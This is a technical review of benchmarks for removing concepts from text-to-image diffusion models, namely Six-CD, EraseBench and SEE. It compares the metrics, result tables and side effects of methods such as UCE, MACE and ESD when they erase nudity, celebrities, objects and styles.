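Ren and colleagues measure removal relative to the base model. If $n_{\text{before}}$ and $n_{\text{after}}$ are the numbers of pictures with the unwanted concept before and after unlearning, removal is

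$$p_{\text{rm}} = 1 - \frac{n_{\text{after}}}{n_{\text{before}}}$$

Suppose 1,000 pictures from the base model include 28 nudes, and unlearning reduces that to 14. The method has removed only half the nudity, although the final rate of 1.4% looks excellent. With stronger prompts, a method might reduce the count from 800 to 120. That is an 85% reduction, but 12% of the pictures still show nudity.

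Moon and colleagues compared I2P with the NSFW prompts that a language model wrote for HUB. The detector flagged 33.9% of the base model's pictures for I2P and 64.7% for HUB's prompts. The table shows the percentage of pictures flagged after unlearning (lower is better) and the percentage removal calculated with the formula (higher is better).

| Method | I2P, flagged | I2P, removal | HUB's prompts, flagged | HUB's prompts, removal |
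|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLD | 16.0 | 53 | 33.9 | 48 |
| Receler | 17.3 | 49 | 27.2 | 58 |
| ESD | 18.9 | 44 | 34.3 | 47 |
| CA | 25.4 | 25 | 43.8 | 32 |
| SA | 25.7 | 24 | 32.7 | 49 |
| MACE | 27.4 | 19 | 34.4 | 47 |
| UCE | 35.6 | −5 | 60.3 | 7 |

MACE removed only 19% of the flagged content on I2P, compared with 47% on HUB's prompts, even though the detector flags fewer of its pictures on I2P (27%) than on HUB's prompts (34%). SLD removes the most on I2P but ranks third on HUB's prompts.

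The formula corrects for how often the base model produces the concept, but not for detector errors. If the detector wrongly flagged 9% of harmless pictures on both sets, a method that removed the concept completely would score about 73% on I2P and 86% on HUB's prompts.

### Choosing prompts that work

Ren and colleagues define a prompt's effectiveness as $n/N$, where $N$ is the number of images generated from it with different random seeds and $n$ is the number in which a detector finds the unwanted content. Most I2P prompts score low, especially for nudity.

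Six-CD merged I2P with three other prompt collections and sorted the prompts by the images they produced. A prompt went into the nudity category if NudeNet found nudity in the image, and into the harm category if only Q16 flagged it. This produced 6,326 harm prompts and 4,518 nudity prompts. Two high-effectiveness subsets keep only the prompts that scored 4/5 or 5/5, with 991 for harm and 1,539 for nudity. One of the collections, MMA, consists of adversarial prompts, so these categories mix ordinary requests with attacks.

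Five pictures per prompt is a small sample. A prompt that produces harmful content 60% of the time still has a 34% chance of doing so in at least four of the five. That may be why the base model's rate on the harm subset is 77%, slightly below the 80% that every prompt had to reach to be included. Six-CD also uses the same detectors to select prompts and to score methods. If Q16 consistently flags harmless pictures from a prompt as harmful, that prompt can enter the subset, and no unlearning method will seem to fix it.

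The subsets save computation, but they are useful only if they rank methods as the full sets do. Ren and colleagues compared nine methods and found correlations between subset and full set of 0.977 for harm and 0.984 for nudity. The values in their comparison table are almost certainly the percentage remaining, although the caption describes them as the percentage removed. For example, SPM has a value of 99.9 for the harm subset, but the suite's detection rates show that it removed essentially nothing (76.8% before and 76.9% after). For SDD, the table gives 27.8, and the detection rates imply that 26% remained.

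The table's value of 16% for SLD on the nudity subset still doesn't fit, because the detection rates imply that about half of the nudity remained. Reading the table in the other direction doesn't change the correlations. Even with a high correlation, the two sets aren't interchangeable, since a simple negative prompt leaves 41% of the harmful pictures on the full set and 57% on the subset.

### Six categories in two groups

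Ren and colleagues call harm and nudity general concepts, because they concern all users and can be expressed in many ways in a prompt. The specific concepts are celebrities, copyrighted characters, objects and art styles. Prompts for these always contain the concept's name, which the researchers insert into four templates.

All the celebrities and some of the characters come from CPDM, a copyright benchmark that Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2024) introduced in *A Dataset and Benchmark for Copyright Infringement Unlearning from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. Ren and colleagues kept only the celebrities whom Stable Diffusion could draw and GIPHY's face detector could recognise.

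| Category | Size | Source | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 991 prompts | Four prompt collections | Q16 |
| Nudity | 1,539 prompts | Four prompt collections | NudeNet |
| Celebrities | 94 names | CPDM | GIPHY's detector |
| Characters | 100 names | CPDM and a list of comic-book characters | Classifier trained for the suite |
| Objects | 10 names | ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs | Classifier trained for the suite |
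| Styles | 10 names | The MACE paper | CLIP score |

Ma and colleagues instead built CPDM from specific pictures that someone might copy: about 1,500 artworks by 100 artists on WikiArt, 200 portraits, 200 cartoon and animation characters, and 200 illustrations that an anonymous artist licensed to them. A captioning tool turned each picture into a prompt, and Stable Diffusion generated nine new pictures for each original.

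They then measured how closely a new picture resembled its original. $M_{\text{sem}}$ is the mean squared difference between the two pictures' CLIP embeddings. $M_{\text{style}}$ compares which visual features tend to occur together at four stages of an image-recognition network, a common way of capturing texture and colour. The combined score is

$$\text{CM} = 1 - \text{Norm}(M_{\text{sem}} \times M_{\text{style}})^2$$

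where Norm limits the product to between 1 and 50 and divides it by 49. A high score means a close resemblance, so unlearning should lower it. Because the formula multiplies the two differences, a near-perfect match in either content or style can be enough for a high score. That could suit a copyright test, but it may also count a new picture of an old subject as a copy. Six-CD takes names from CPDM but not this metric, and its detectors ask only whether the character is present at all.

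### What ten methods removed

Three of the ten methods are new to this report. NEG uses the unwanted concept as a negative prompt. At each step, the model's prediction for the negative prompt replaces its prediction without a prompt in the guidance formula, so guidance pushes the picture away from the concept. SEGA also adjusts the guidance while the model runs. EMCID computes new weights directly, as UCE does, but edits different layers.

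Ren and colleagues removed one concept at a time from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table shows the percentage of pictures in which the detector still found the target, except in the last column, which gives the CLIP similarity between the pictures and the removed style. Lower is better for both measures.

| Method | Harm | Nudity | Celebrities | Characters | Objects | Styles (CLIP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
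| Base model | 77 | 81 | 94 | 97 | 93 | 0.314 |
| MACE | 27 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0.267 |
| SDD | 20 | 4 | 25 | 4 | 17 | 0.279 |
| ESD | 51 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 0.224 |
| UCE | 54 | 11 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 0.249 |
| SLD | 31 | 42 | 0 | 8 | 9 | 0.228 |
| NEG | 45 | 21 | 24 | 18 | 45 | 0.276 |
| SPM | 77 | 80 | 4 | 12 | 50 | 0.306 |
| FMN | 72 | 80 | 31 | 14 | 70 | 0.283 |
| EMCID | 77 | 81 | 34 | 29 | 62 | 0.314 |
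| SEGA | 17 | 54 | 87 | 93 | 89 | 0.311 |

General concepts are harder to remove. All of the ten methods except SDD and SEGA have their worst detection rate on harm or nudity. The SPM and EMCID papers both tested nudity removal with I2P, yet in Six-CD neither method lowers the nudity rate by even one percentage point. Differences in settings might explain some of this, but a prompt set that rarely triggers the concept can hide this kind of failure.

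Ren and colleagues suggest that methods such as ESD struggle because they accept only a few words as the target, while harm can be described in almost unlimited ways. That seems plausible, but the suite can't show whether the difficulty comes from the type of concept or the type of prompt, because every celebrity prompt contains the celebrity's name, while many harm prompts only imply the harm. Celebrities might be just as hard to remove if the prompts described their faces without naming them.

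Six-CD states in its discussion that ESD and MACE both leave around 55% of harmful pictures, but its detailed results give 51% for ESD and 27% for MACE. The discussion perhaps named MACE by mistake instead of UCE.

Ren and colleagues also conclude that a method that succeeds on one concept succeeds on the others in the same group. The evidence is good for celebrities and characters, where the correlation across methods is 0.94. It is weaker for harm and nudity, where the correlation is 0.65 and, with only ten methods, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.91. For example, SEGA leaves less harmful content than SLD but more nudity.

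The results for specific concepts come from five randomly chosen names per category, such as five of the 94 celebrities. The published error bars are below three percentage points, but they seem to reflect only the number of pictures, so choosing five different names could shift the results by more than that. In a side experiment with FMN on six celebrities, an optional training step improved removal for some and worsened it for others.

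Styles are a weak point of Six-CD, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. No CLIP score clearly marks a style as removed, because even a picture with no trace of Van Gogh has some similarity to the words "Van Gogh". ESD's score of 0.224 is clearly lower than the base model's 0.314, but it doesn't measure how many pictures a viewer would still recognise as Van Gogh's.

The prompts are also much less effective on newer models. The nudity subset triggers nudity in 81% of pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 but only 17% from Stable Diffusion 3, which is still about three times the rate for I2P prompts on that model. Because effectiveness depends on both the prompt and the model, researchers would need to select prompts again for each new base model.

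ESD ran on Stable Diffusion 3, although *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* describes the two as incompatible. ESD left celebrities in 39% of pictures and characters in all of them. All the detection rates for specific concepts after unlearning on this model are multiples of 1/28, which suggests that each was measured on only 28 pictures.

### Up to 100 removals at once

A developer who wants to block one celebrity usually wants to block many, so Ren and colleagues tried removing many celebrities from a single model and, in a separate test, up to 100 characters. NEG and SLD failed once the list exceeded 50 names, lowering the detection rate by at most 20%.

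The supplement to the published version of *Six-CD* (2025) gives results for blocking characters in Stable Diffusion 1.5. NEG left the target in 21% of pictures when blocking one character and 81% when blocking 100. For SLD, the rate rose from 8% to 75%. UCE's rate was 1.4% for one character and 0.75% for 100.

NEG and SLD have to put all the names into one negative prompt. With 100 names, that prompt exceeds the 77-token limit of Stable Diffusion 1.5's text encoder, so most of them probably never reach the encoder. SEGA processes each name separately, so it avoids this limit, but with 50 names it needed 170 seconds per picture instead of about 10, and with 100 it ran out of memory.

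The two best methods for removing many concepts both use closed-form edits. Ren and colleagues suggest that changes to linear layers are easier to combine than changes elsewhere in the network. UCE is also fast, taking 9 seconds for one concept and 48 seconds for 100. SPM's separate add-ons took two and a half hours for one concept and more than ten days for 100.

These results cover only removal, and UCE is much worse at retention. Its FID rose sharply when it removed 100 concepts, while the FID of SPM and EMCID stayed stable. In another test, Ren and colleagues removed 1, 10 or 50 celebrities and checked whether the model could still draw 44 others. Images of the others got worse after one removal with ESD and after ten with UCE. After 50 removals, the model still drew them well only with EMCID, NEG or SLD. But NEG and SLD had hardly removed anyone, and EMCID had removed less than the other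 methods, so no method both removed 50 celebrities reliably and kept the other 44.

### The rest of the prompt

One of the suite's example prompts describes Iron Man in his armour, watching fireworks by a lake at night. After SDD removes Iron Man from the model, the generated picture lacks both him and the fireworks. Neither a detector for Iron Man nor a retention test on harmless prompts would reveal this damage. Users may not know that a name in their prompt is blocked, and they would still expect the fireworks.

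To measure this kind of damage, Ren and colleagues built the Dual-Version Dataset, which contains each prompt with and without the unwanted concept. For celebrities and characters, they had ChatGPT write templates such as "{celebrity} is dancing in the rain", and the harmless version is simply "dancing in the rain". For harm and nudity, they deleted the unwanted words by hand. The unlearned model $G$ draws the version with the concept, $p_{\text{with}}$, and CLIP compares the picture with the harmless version, $p_{\text{without}}$:

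$$s_{\text{in}} = \cos\big(E_{\text{image}}(G(p_{\text{with}})),\ E_{\text{text}}(p_{\text{without}})\big)$$

$E_{\text{image}}$ and $E_{\text{text}}$ are CLIP's embeddings, and a higher score means better in-prompt retention.

The CLIP score agrees fairly well with human judgement. Fifteen people looked at 50 pairs of pictures from different methods and chose the one in each pair that better matched the harmless prompt. Their choices agreed with the score 87% of the time, and 95% of the time when the two pictures' scores differed by more than 0.03.

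For all ten methods, the in-prompt score was lower than the ordinary CLIP score on harmless prompts. The two scores used different prompts, so Ren and colleagues repeated the comparison with the harmless halves of the Dual-Version Dataset. The gap remained in almost every case. They conclude that unlearning does more harm to the rest of a risky prompt than to entirely harmless prompts.

Some of the gap probably has another cause. Ren and colleagues also tested EMCID on DPO-Diffusion, a version of Stable Diffusion tuned to human preferences, where it barely reduced nudity, from 89.6% of pictures to 89.4%. Its in-prompt score for nudity was still only 0.293, compared with 0.332 on harmless prompts. EMCID removed so little that it can hardly have caused the whole difference. The pictures still contain nudity that the harmless text doesn't mention, which may itself lower the similarity. The drop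 from the base model's own in-prompt score would be a fairer measure of damage.

MACE lost the most on both kinds of prompt. It uses a segmentation tool to find the part of the picture that shows the target and trains mainly on that area. Ren and colleagues suspect that this neglects the rest of the picture. When they removed styles, which cover the whole picture, they left out the segmentation, and MACE then retained the rest of the prompt well.

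A single similarity score also can't show which part of the prompt is missing from the image, the lake or the fireworks. HUB instead has a vision-language model answer a separate question about each remaining object.

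## EraseBench and SEE: damage to related concepts and survival of sub-concepts

Six-CD's in-prompt test checks harmless things that share a prompt with the target. Unlearning can also damage concepts that resemble the target. A model that has unlearned cats should still draw tigers, but it should no longer draw kittens. UnlearnCanvas can hardly test either requirement because its object classes are mostly unrelated. EraseBench concentrates on damage to related concepts. SEE (Side Effect Evaluation) also systematically tests whether sub-concepts survive, for example by asking for a red car after a method has removed "vehicle".

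### Four relations

Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *EraseBench*, collected more than 100 concepts and over 1,000 prompts. The published version of their paper, *Erasing More Than Intended?*, has a new title and more results than the first. Each test removes one main concept from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then prompts the model for related ones. The suite covers four relations:

- Similar objects look alike. One test removes "cat" and asks for a tiger, a cheetah, a lynx and a panther.
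- Similar artists have related styles. One test removes Van Gogh and asks for Paul Cézanne and Émile Bernard.
- Subsets and supersets belong to the same hierarchy. One test removes "goldfish" and asks for a guppy.
- Pairs go together in language or culture. One test removes "sun" and asks for the moon.

Amara and colleagues expected trouble with these concepts because the base model itself mixes them up. They used a tool that shows which parts of a picture each word of the prompt influenced. When "snake" and "turtle" were in one prompt, they influenced overlapping areas, while "cat" and "elephant" influenced separate ones.

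EraseBench found related concepts by giving a language model one worked example (cat, with three paraphrases and four lookalikes) and asking it to do the same for other concepts. It also drew on the ImageNet hierarchy and took its artists from WikiArt. People then checked whether existing image models could draw each concept and dropped the ones that models consistently got wrong. A language model wrote more than ten prompts for each remaining concept, ranging from "A tiger" to a long description of a tiger on a rocky outcrop.

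EraseBench's names for the relations don't always fit its lists. Goldfish and guppies are both fish, but neither is a kind of the other, and the same is true of latte and espresso or crocodile and alligator. A real superset test would remove "goldfish" and prompt for a fish. Many of the "paraphrases" are actually subsets, such as tabby for cat, beagle for dog, and polar bear for bear. EraseBench therefore tests whether sub-concepts survive, but mostly under the heading of paraphrases.

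### Efficacy, generality and sensitivity

CLIP classifies each picture by picking the concept name that best matches it. Efficacy is the percentage of pictures for the main concept that CLIP still recognises as that concept. Generality is the same percentage for the paraphrases, and sensitivity is the same for the related concepts that the model should keep. Despite their names, efficacy and generality are better when lower, while sensitivity is better when higher.

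A harmonic mean combines the three, after turning the first two around:

$$H = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{100-\text{efficacy}} + \dfrac{1}{100-\text{generality}} + \dfrac{1}{\text{sensitivity}}}$$

For similar objects, ESD has an efficacy of 24.5, a generality of 50.5 and a sensitivity of 65.9. The formula subtracts the first two from 100, so it combines 75.5, 49.5 and 65.9 into a score of 61.7. An ordinary average would give 63.6. The difference is larger for a method with more uneven values, such as UCE, which gets 49.3 instead of 57.5.

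The table shows the averages over ten similar-object tests, in per cent.

| Method | Efficacy (lower is better) | Generality (lower is better) | Sensitivity (higher is better) | Combined (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 86.5 | 90.2 | 85.0 | 16.0 |
| Receler | 8.1 | 20.0 | 65.4 | 77.6 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 39.1 | 64.3 | 69.9 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 37.7 | 66.4 | 69.8 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 50.5 | 65.9 | 61.7 |
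| UCE | 41.8 | 68.3 | 82.7 | 49.3 |

UCE does almost no measurable damage to similar objects. Its sensitivity of 82.7% is within the error margin of the base model's 85.0%. But it still produces the target 41.8% of the time and the paraphrases 68.3% of the time, so it has the lowest combined score of the five methods. Unlike the UnlearnCanvas average, the combined score gives more weight to removal, because two of its three parts measure it.

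UCE also came last in UnlearnCanvas, but because of poor retention. UnlearnCanvas's use of alphabetical substitutes for UCE may explain some of this reversal, whereas Amara and colleagues used the default or best settings from each method's paper.

The averages hide large differences between concepts. Receler's sensitivity is similar to that of ESD, MACE and AdvUnlearn, but after it removes "cat", CLIP recognises only 27% of the tigers, compared with at least 86% for the other methods. UCE can also damage related concepts. When it removes "goat", the share of sheep recognised falls from 99% to 37%. AdvUnlearn reduces the share of cats recognised to 19% but leaves kittens at 87%, even though it trains against adversarial prompts.

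The next table covers the other three relations. Its combined scores use the same formula without generality. For pairs, only sensitivity is available.

| Method | Artists: efficacy | Artists: sensitivity | Artists: combined | Subsets: efficacy | Subsets: sensitivity | Subsets: combined | Pairs: sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 72.3 | 69.1 | 39.5 | 83.3 | 92.1 | 28.3 | 88.5 |
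| UCE | 21.1 | 61.0 | 68.8 | 51.1 | 87.5 | 62.7 | 86.1 |
| MACE | 20.2 | 49.2 | 60.9 | 13.9 | 66.9 | 75.3 | 70.7 |
| ESD | 15.1 | 40.3 | 54.7 | 18.1 | 65.1 | 72.5 | 70.6 |
| AdvUnlearn | 14.5 | 27.4 | 41.5 | 7.4 | 60.1 | 72.9 | 64.6 |
| Receler | 8.7 | 22.8 | 36.5 | 4.2 | 36.7 | 53.1 | 57.5 |

Receler ranks first for similar objects but last for artists, where its combined score is even lower than that of the base model, which has had no artists removed. When Receler removes a painter, CLIP recognises related painters in only 23% of their pictures.

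Pairs are a weaker test because the table gives no efficacy score for them. UCE has the highest score, 86.1%, but a model that had unlearned nothing would get 88.5%. UCE's score could mean that it removed the sun without damaging the moon, or that it barely removed the sun.

### Recognisable but distorted

CLIP may still classify an image of a five-legged tiger as a tiger, so Amara and colleagues added two automatic measures and a small human study, mainly for UCE, MACE and AdvUnlearn.

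The first measure, Gecko, checks a picture against its prompt by having a vision-language model answer questions about the picture, such as whether an object is present. The evaluation covered 6,246 pairs of pictures and prompts from tests that removed "cat", "goat", "goldfish" or Van Gogh. On prompts for concepts the model should keep, the base model scored 77.6, compared with 74.3 for UCE, 68.6 for AdvUnlearn and 67.9 for MACE. All three drops are statistically significant. On prompts for the removed concepts, scores fell much further, as intended, from 84.1 to between 38 and 58.

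Gecko scores, like CLIP scores, mostly show UCE doing the least damage. But on the subset of questions about whether a similar object was present, AdvUnlearn scored 83.1%, above UCE at 80.3% and MACE at 67.1%. The base model scored 89.0%.

The second measure is an artifact score from a model that predicts human feedback on pictures. Higher is better, meaning fewer visible distortions.

| Method | Removes "cat" | Removes "goat" | Removes "lock" | Removes "goldfish" |
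|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 87.7 | 83.2 | 85.2 | 84.2 |
| UCE | 72.4 | 75.0 | 78.9 | 74.6 |
| MACE | 73.5 | 72.0 | 72.8 | 72.6 |
| AdvUnlearn | 74.6 | 69.8 | 66.2 | 71.9 |

Here UCE loses much of its advantage. After the removal of "cat", it scores lowest of the three, although CLIP still recognises 90% of the tigers it generates. The common faults are misplaced body parts, cropped or shrunken animals, nonsense text and blur. A separate aesthetic score also fell for "cat", "goat" and "goldfish", but stayed level or rose slightly for "lock". Amara and colleagues didn't use these scores for artists because the underlying model wasn't trained to judge artistic style.

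In the human study, 11 participants each compared 50 pairs of pictures, one from the base model and one from the model after UCE. All showed concepts the model should have kept. For each pair, participants chose which picture had better quality, which was less distorted and which matched its label better, or answered "neutral". They preferred the base model on quality and distortion. Their answers on label match were closer to neutral, which fits CLIP's high sensitivity score for UCE. Another nine people gave similar answers for AdvUnlearn. The study agrees with the artifact scores but offers only modest support for them, because the first group all came from the researchers' own institution.

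### Protecting the neighbours

Some methods accept a retain set, a list of concepts to protect during unlearning. Amara and colleagues added the related concepts to this set one by one. When removing "cat", for example, they protected "tiger", then "panther" as well.

Protecting unrelated things such as a house, an elephant and a boat didn't prevent the distortions. Protecting similar animals helped, though the pictures were still worse than before unlearning. But with each similar animal added to the retain set, the cat reappeared a little more. The evidence is a set of example pictures, so it shows the direction of the trade-off but not its size.

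For methods that edit linear weights, such as UCE, there is a simple reason to expect this trade-off. Suppose the embedding of "cat" is close to a mixture of the protected embeddings $c_j$ with weights $a_j$. If the new matrix $W$ gives every protected word its old output, then

$$W c_{\text{cat}} \approx \sum_j a_j W c_j = \sum_j a_j W^{\text{old}} c_j \approx W^{\text{old}} c_{\text{cat}}$$

and "cat" gets roughly its old output too. A few animals won't reproduce the embedding exactly, but each addition to the list can bring the mixture closer. UCE balances removal against protection instead of enforcing either exactly, so in practice it would partly fail at both.

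Choosing a better substitute for the target can also limit the damage. Amara and colleagues steered Van Gogh towards "Post-Impressionism" and Grumpy Cat towards "Internet meme", with no consistent benefit, perhaps because those substitutes were too broad. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025) compared seven substitutes for each target: a synonym, two close relatives, the parent category, two unrelated concepts and an empty prompt. A synonym did the least damage but also removed the least. A close relative, such as another spaniel in place of an English springer, preserved other concepts best while still removing the target.

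Removing the main concept together with its paraphrases also gave cleaner pictures of similar objects. The average artifact score was 78.3, compared with 71.9 for removing the main concept alone and 71.4 for removing it with unrelated concepts. This is surprising because one might expect removing more words to do more harm, and the paper doesn't explain the result.

Newer methods try to build the distinction into the edit. Lee and colleagues allow only weight changes orthogonal to the directions that similar concepts use, which greatly improved retention within a domain. Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, use a small bank of concepts to keep when computing the direction to remove, but one parameter still sets the balance between removal and preservation. According to *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), methods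 that edit only the part of the image showing the target can still weaken similar categories, because they determine where to erase but not which meanings to preserve.

### SEE's tree of objects and attributes

EraseBench lists a few hand-checked relatives per concept. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) instead generates relatives by rule. It takes 79 objects from COCO, leaving out "person", and groups them into 11 superclasses such as "vehicle" and "animal". Each object can have a size (small, medium or large), a colour (red, green or blue) and a material (wooden, rubber or metallic). Any attribute can be absent, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts per object and 5,056 in total.

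The concepts form a tree, with "vehicle" at the top, "car" below it, and "red car" and "small red wooden car" further down. Removing a concept should also remove everything below it and leave the rest of the tree intact. Target accuracy is the share of pictures in which a removed concept still appears, so lower is better. Preserve accuracy is the share in which a concept that should survive appears, so higher is better. CLIP judges the pictures as a classifier, and three vision-language models judge them by answering questions such as "Is there a car in the image?"

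Saha and colleagues tested six methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with four images per prompt. One of the methods, RECE, is closed-form, like UCE. The table gives the results measured with CLIP, in per cent. The last column shows how often an attribute of the removed object appears on another object in the image.

| Method | Target accuracy (lower is better) | Preserve accuracy (higher is better) | Attribute leakage (lower is better) |
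|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 92.7 | 92.2 | 35.0 |
| RECE | 23.1 | 57.6 | 57.3 |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7 | 54.9 | 60.0 |
| MACE | 28.7 | 55.5 | 58.9 |
| UCE | 30.0 | 66.9 | 52.1 |
| ESD | 32.8 | 53.9 | 60.9 |
| SPM | 34.4 | 53.3 | 61.1 |

### Damage to the rest of the tree

The first side effect is damage to related concepts. Saha and colleagues measured the distance between concepts by the similarity of their prompts' CLIP embeddings and by the number of attributes added, deleted or changed to turn one prompt into the other, so "small red car" is two steps from "car". Concepts closer to the target were damaged more. After four of the methods removed "cup", the share of recognised wine glasses fell from 91% to between 41% and 47%. In one example, every method that removed "blue couch" also stopped the model from producing a blue chair.

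Removal also got weaker with distance from the target concept. In another example, the methods removed "bird", but the edited models still drew a red bird. This makes it hard to choose the strength of an edit, since a stronger one might remove the red bird but would probably damage more related concepts.

SEE finds much more damage than EraseBench does. Its preserve accuracy covers all the remaining objects, not only those similar to the erased one, yet it falls to 67% with UCE and below 60% with the other methods. In EraseBench, UCE kept 83% of similar objects, and all five methods kept 100% of the houses and hot air balloons. Both suites used Stable Diffusion 1.4 with CLIP as a classifier, but SEE's prompts are stranger because they pair every object with every attribute, including wooden sheep and rubber broccoli. The base model scores 92% on these prompts, but a slightly damaged model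 may fail on them before it fails on ordinary ones.

Some objects seem easier to remove than others partly because the base model draws them less reliably. UCE left forks in 9.5% of pictures and couches in 34.5%, but the base model produced recognisable forks in only 37.3% of pictures and couches in 96.7%. With Six-CD's formula, which measures removal relative to the base model, UCE removed 75% of the forks and 64% of the couches. The gap is larger for MACE, which removed 58% of the forks and 24% of the couches.

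### A car after the removal of "vehicle"

The second side effect, evasion, occurs when sub-concepts survive the removal of their superclass. For example, Saha and colleagues removed "vehicle" and then prompted for cars, buses and their variants. The table shows the percentage of cases in which CLIP still recognised the superclass, with the range across the six methods. Lower percentages are better.

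| Superclass | Examples | Base model | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | chair, bed | 97 | 89–97 |
| Vehicle | car, boat | 96 | 92–95 |
| Animal | dog, zebra | 93 | 90–95 |
| Food | pizza, apple | 94 | 88–94 |
| Outdoor | bench, stop sign | 91 | 89–93 |
| Appliance | oven, toaster | 91 | 88–91 |
| Sports | kite, skis | 88 | 81–85 |
| Accessory | tie, umbrella | 92 | 75–82 |
| Electronic | laptop, cell phone | 86 | 79–81 |
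| Kitchen | fork, bowl | 95 | 59–66 |
| Indoor | clock, teddy bear | 86 | 57–62 |

For seven of the 11 superclasses, every method leaves more than 80%, though the count in the paper's text is eight. In several of these superclasses, the methods remove almost nothing.

Some rows aren't fair tests. A fork isn't a kind of kitchen, and a teddy bear isn't a kind of "indoor", so it isn't clear that a method that removes "kitchen" should also remove forks. The sub-concepts listed under furniture, vehicles, animals, food and appliances do belong to those categories, and their survival rate is 88% to 97%.

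The contrast with the first test suggests that these methods remove words more than meanings. Prompts that contain the removed word, such as "red cup" after "cup" is removed, bring back the target in about a quarter to a third of the pictures, while "car" does so about nine times in ten after "vehicle" is removed. EraseBench's generality scores show a milder version of the same problem, perhaps because "kitten" and "cat" are closer in the text encoder than "car" and "vehicle". Receler had the best generality on EraseBench by a wide margin, but SEE didn't test it. Dai and colleagues designed HGSS for this kind of case.

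How much evasion matters depends on the request, since a user who removes "vehicle" may not want to lose bicycles and boats. It matters most when a broad word such as "violence" or "nudity" is meant to cover everything harmful, but SEE contains no such targets.

### Wooden birds

The third side effect is attribute leakage. Saha and colleagues removed an object from a model, then prompted the model for it with an attribute and alongside something else, such as a wooden bench and a bird. After unlearning, the bench disappeared and the bird became wooden. A map of the influence of the word "wooden" showed that it had moved from the bench to the bird.

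Putting an attribute on the wrong object is a specific kind of in-prompt damage that Six-CD doesn't measure separately. Even the base model does this 35% of the time, and unlearning raises the rate by 17 (UCE) to 26 (SPM) percentage points.

Leakage is highest for size, at 67% to 76% in the four methods with separate figures, and Saha and colleagues single it out for that reason. But the base model already had 55% leakage for size. Leakage for colour rose more consistently, from 20% in the base model to between 46% and 50%. Colour is probably also better evidence, because size is relative. If the couch vanishes from a picture of a large couch and a donut, the donut may fill the frame and look large even if the attribute hasn't transferred.

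Saha and colleagues also looked at the model's attention to the removed word. This attention tended to scatter over the picture when removal failed and the object still appeared, and it stayed concentrated when removal worked. This is the opposite of an ordinary model, where attention is concentrated for objects that appear. The correlation may help to diagnose failures, but it doesn't show that scattered attention causes them.

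### Removing 63 variants, one by one or together

If "red couch" survives the removal of "couch", one remedy is to remove the variants as well. Saha and colleagues removed each object's 63 variants either all at once or one at a time, and removing them one at a time gave clearly lower target accuracy. In the published examples, every method still drew a couch after all-at-once removal, while only RECE and MACE drew something like one after one-at-a-time removal. When the target was a teddy bear, no method drew one after one-at-a-time removal.

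They reported only target accuracy for this experiment, which makes the advantage of step-by-step removal hard to interpret. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, step-by-step removal also kept removal scores high, but retention collapsed. A model that has lost most of its abilities will also fail to draw a couch, so step-by-step removal could look better in SEE because it damages the model more broadly.

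Lee and colleagues give a mathematical reason for caution. Let $L$ be the model's loss on the concepts it should keep, and $\Delta$ the total change in its weights. Then, to a second-order approximation,

$$|L_{\text{after}} - L_{\text{before}}| \le \|\nabla L\|\,\|\Delta\| + \tfrac{1}{2}\|H\|\,\|\Delta\|^2$$

where $\nabla L$ and $H$ are the slope and curvature of the loss at the original weights. Small changes therefore guarantee little damage. The guarantee gets weaker as the changes add up, and 63 successive edits could add up to a lot. The bound doesn't prove that they must do harm, since the weights could move in harmless directions. The two studies also used different methods, and SEE's variants of one object are more alike than the 12 separate styles or objects in Lee and colleagues' test. Preserve accuracy after each step would settle the matter.

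SEE is also narrower than its size suggests. It covers only everyday objects and attributes that a recognition model can detect, so it contains no artists, celebrities or NSFW content. The paper says it covers closed-form methods and lists the exclusion of fine-tuning methods as a limitation, but its main results include ESD and AdvUnlearn, which both use fine-tuning. The more detailed results roughly match the stated scope. The breakdowns by object and attribute, and the repeat experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, cover only UCE, RECE, MACE and SPM. The averages on those two models are within about a point of those on 1.4.

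### Relations that nobody listed

A suite built on relations can find damage only where its designers looked for it. HUB's pinpoint-ness and EMMA's similar-concept score also concentrate on concepts close to the target. Bui and colleagues tested more widely. They chose 25 ImageNet concepts in five groups (dogs, vehicles, instruments, buildings and equipment), removed one, and generated 500 pictures of each concept. The effect of removing $c_e$ on another concept $c_j$ is

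$$\Delta(c_e, c_j) = G_0(c_j) - G_{c_e}(c_j)$$

where $G_0$ and $G_{c_e}$ are the shares of pictures that an ImageNet classifier recognises before and after the removal, counting its top five guesses.

Most of the damage was to related concepts, as EraseBench assumes. Removing "English springer" made the model worse at generating other dogs but didn't affect most vehicles and buildings. The damage wasn't symmetrical, so a test that removes "cat" and checks tigers can't show what removing "tiger" would do to cats.

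But two concepts, "bell cote" (a small housing for church bells) and "oboe", got worse whatever Bui and colleagues removed, even when the target was Taylor Swift or nudity. The base model drew both recognisably only about 60% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for most other concepts. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the two fragile concepts were "bell cote" and "projector".

No list of similar objects would link Taylor Swift to an oboe. EraseBench is especially likely to miss this kind of damage because its human check removed concepts that models struggled to draw. Its examples of unrelated concepts, the house and the hot air balloon, are ones the base model always draws correctly. A better control group would include concepts the model can barely draw. *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (2026) argues more generally for tests that go beyond a fixed set of prompts.

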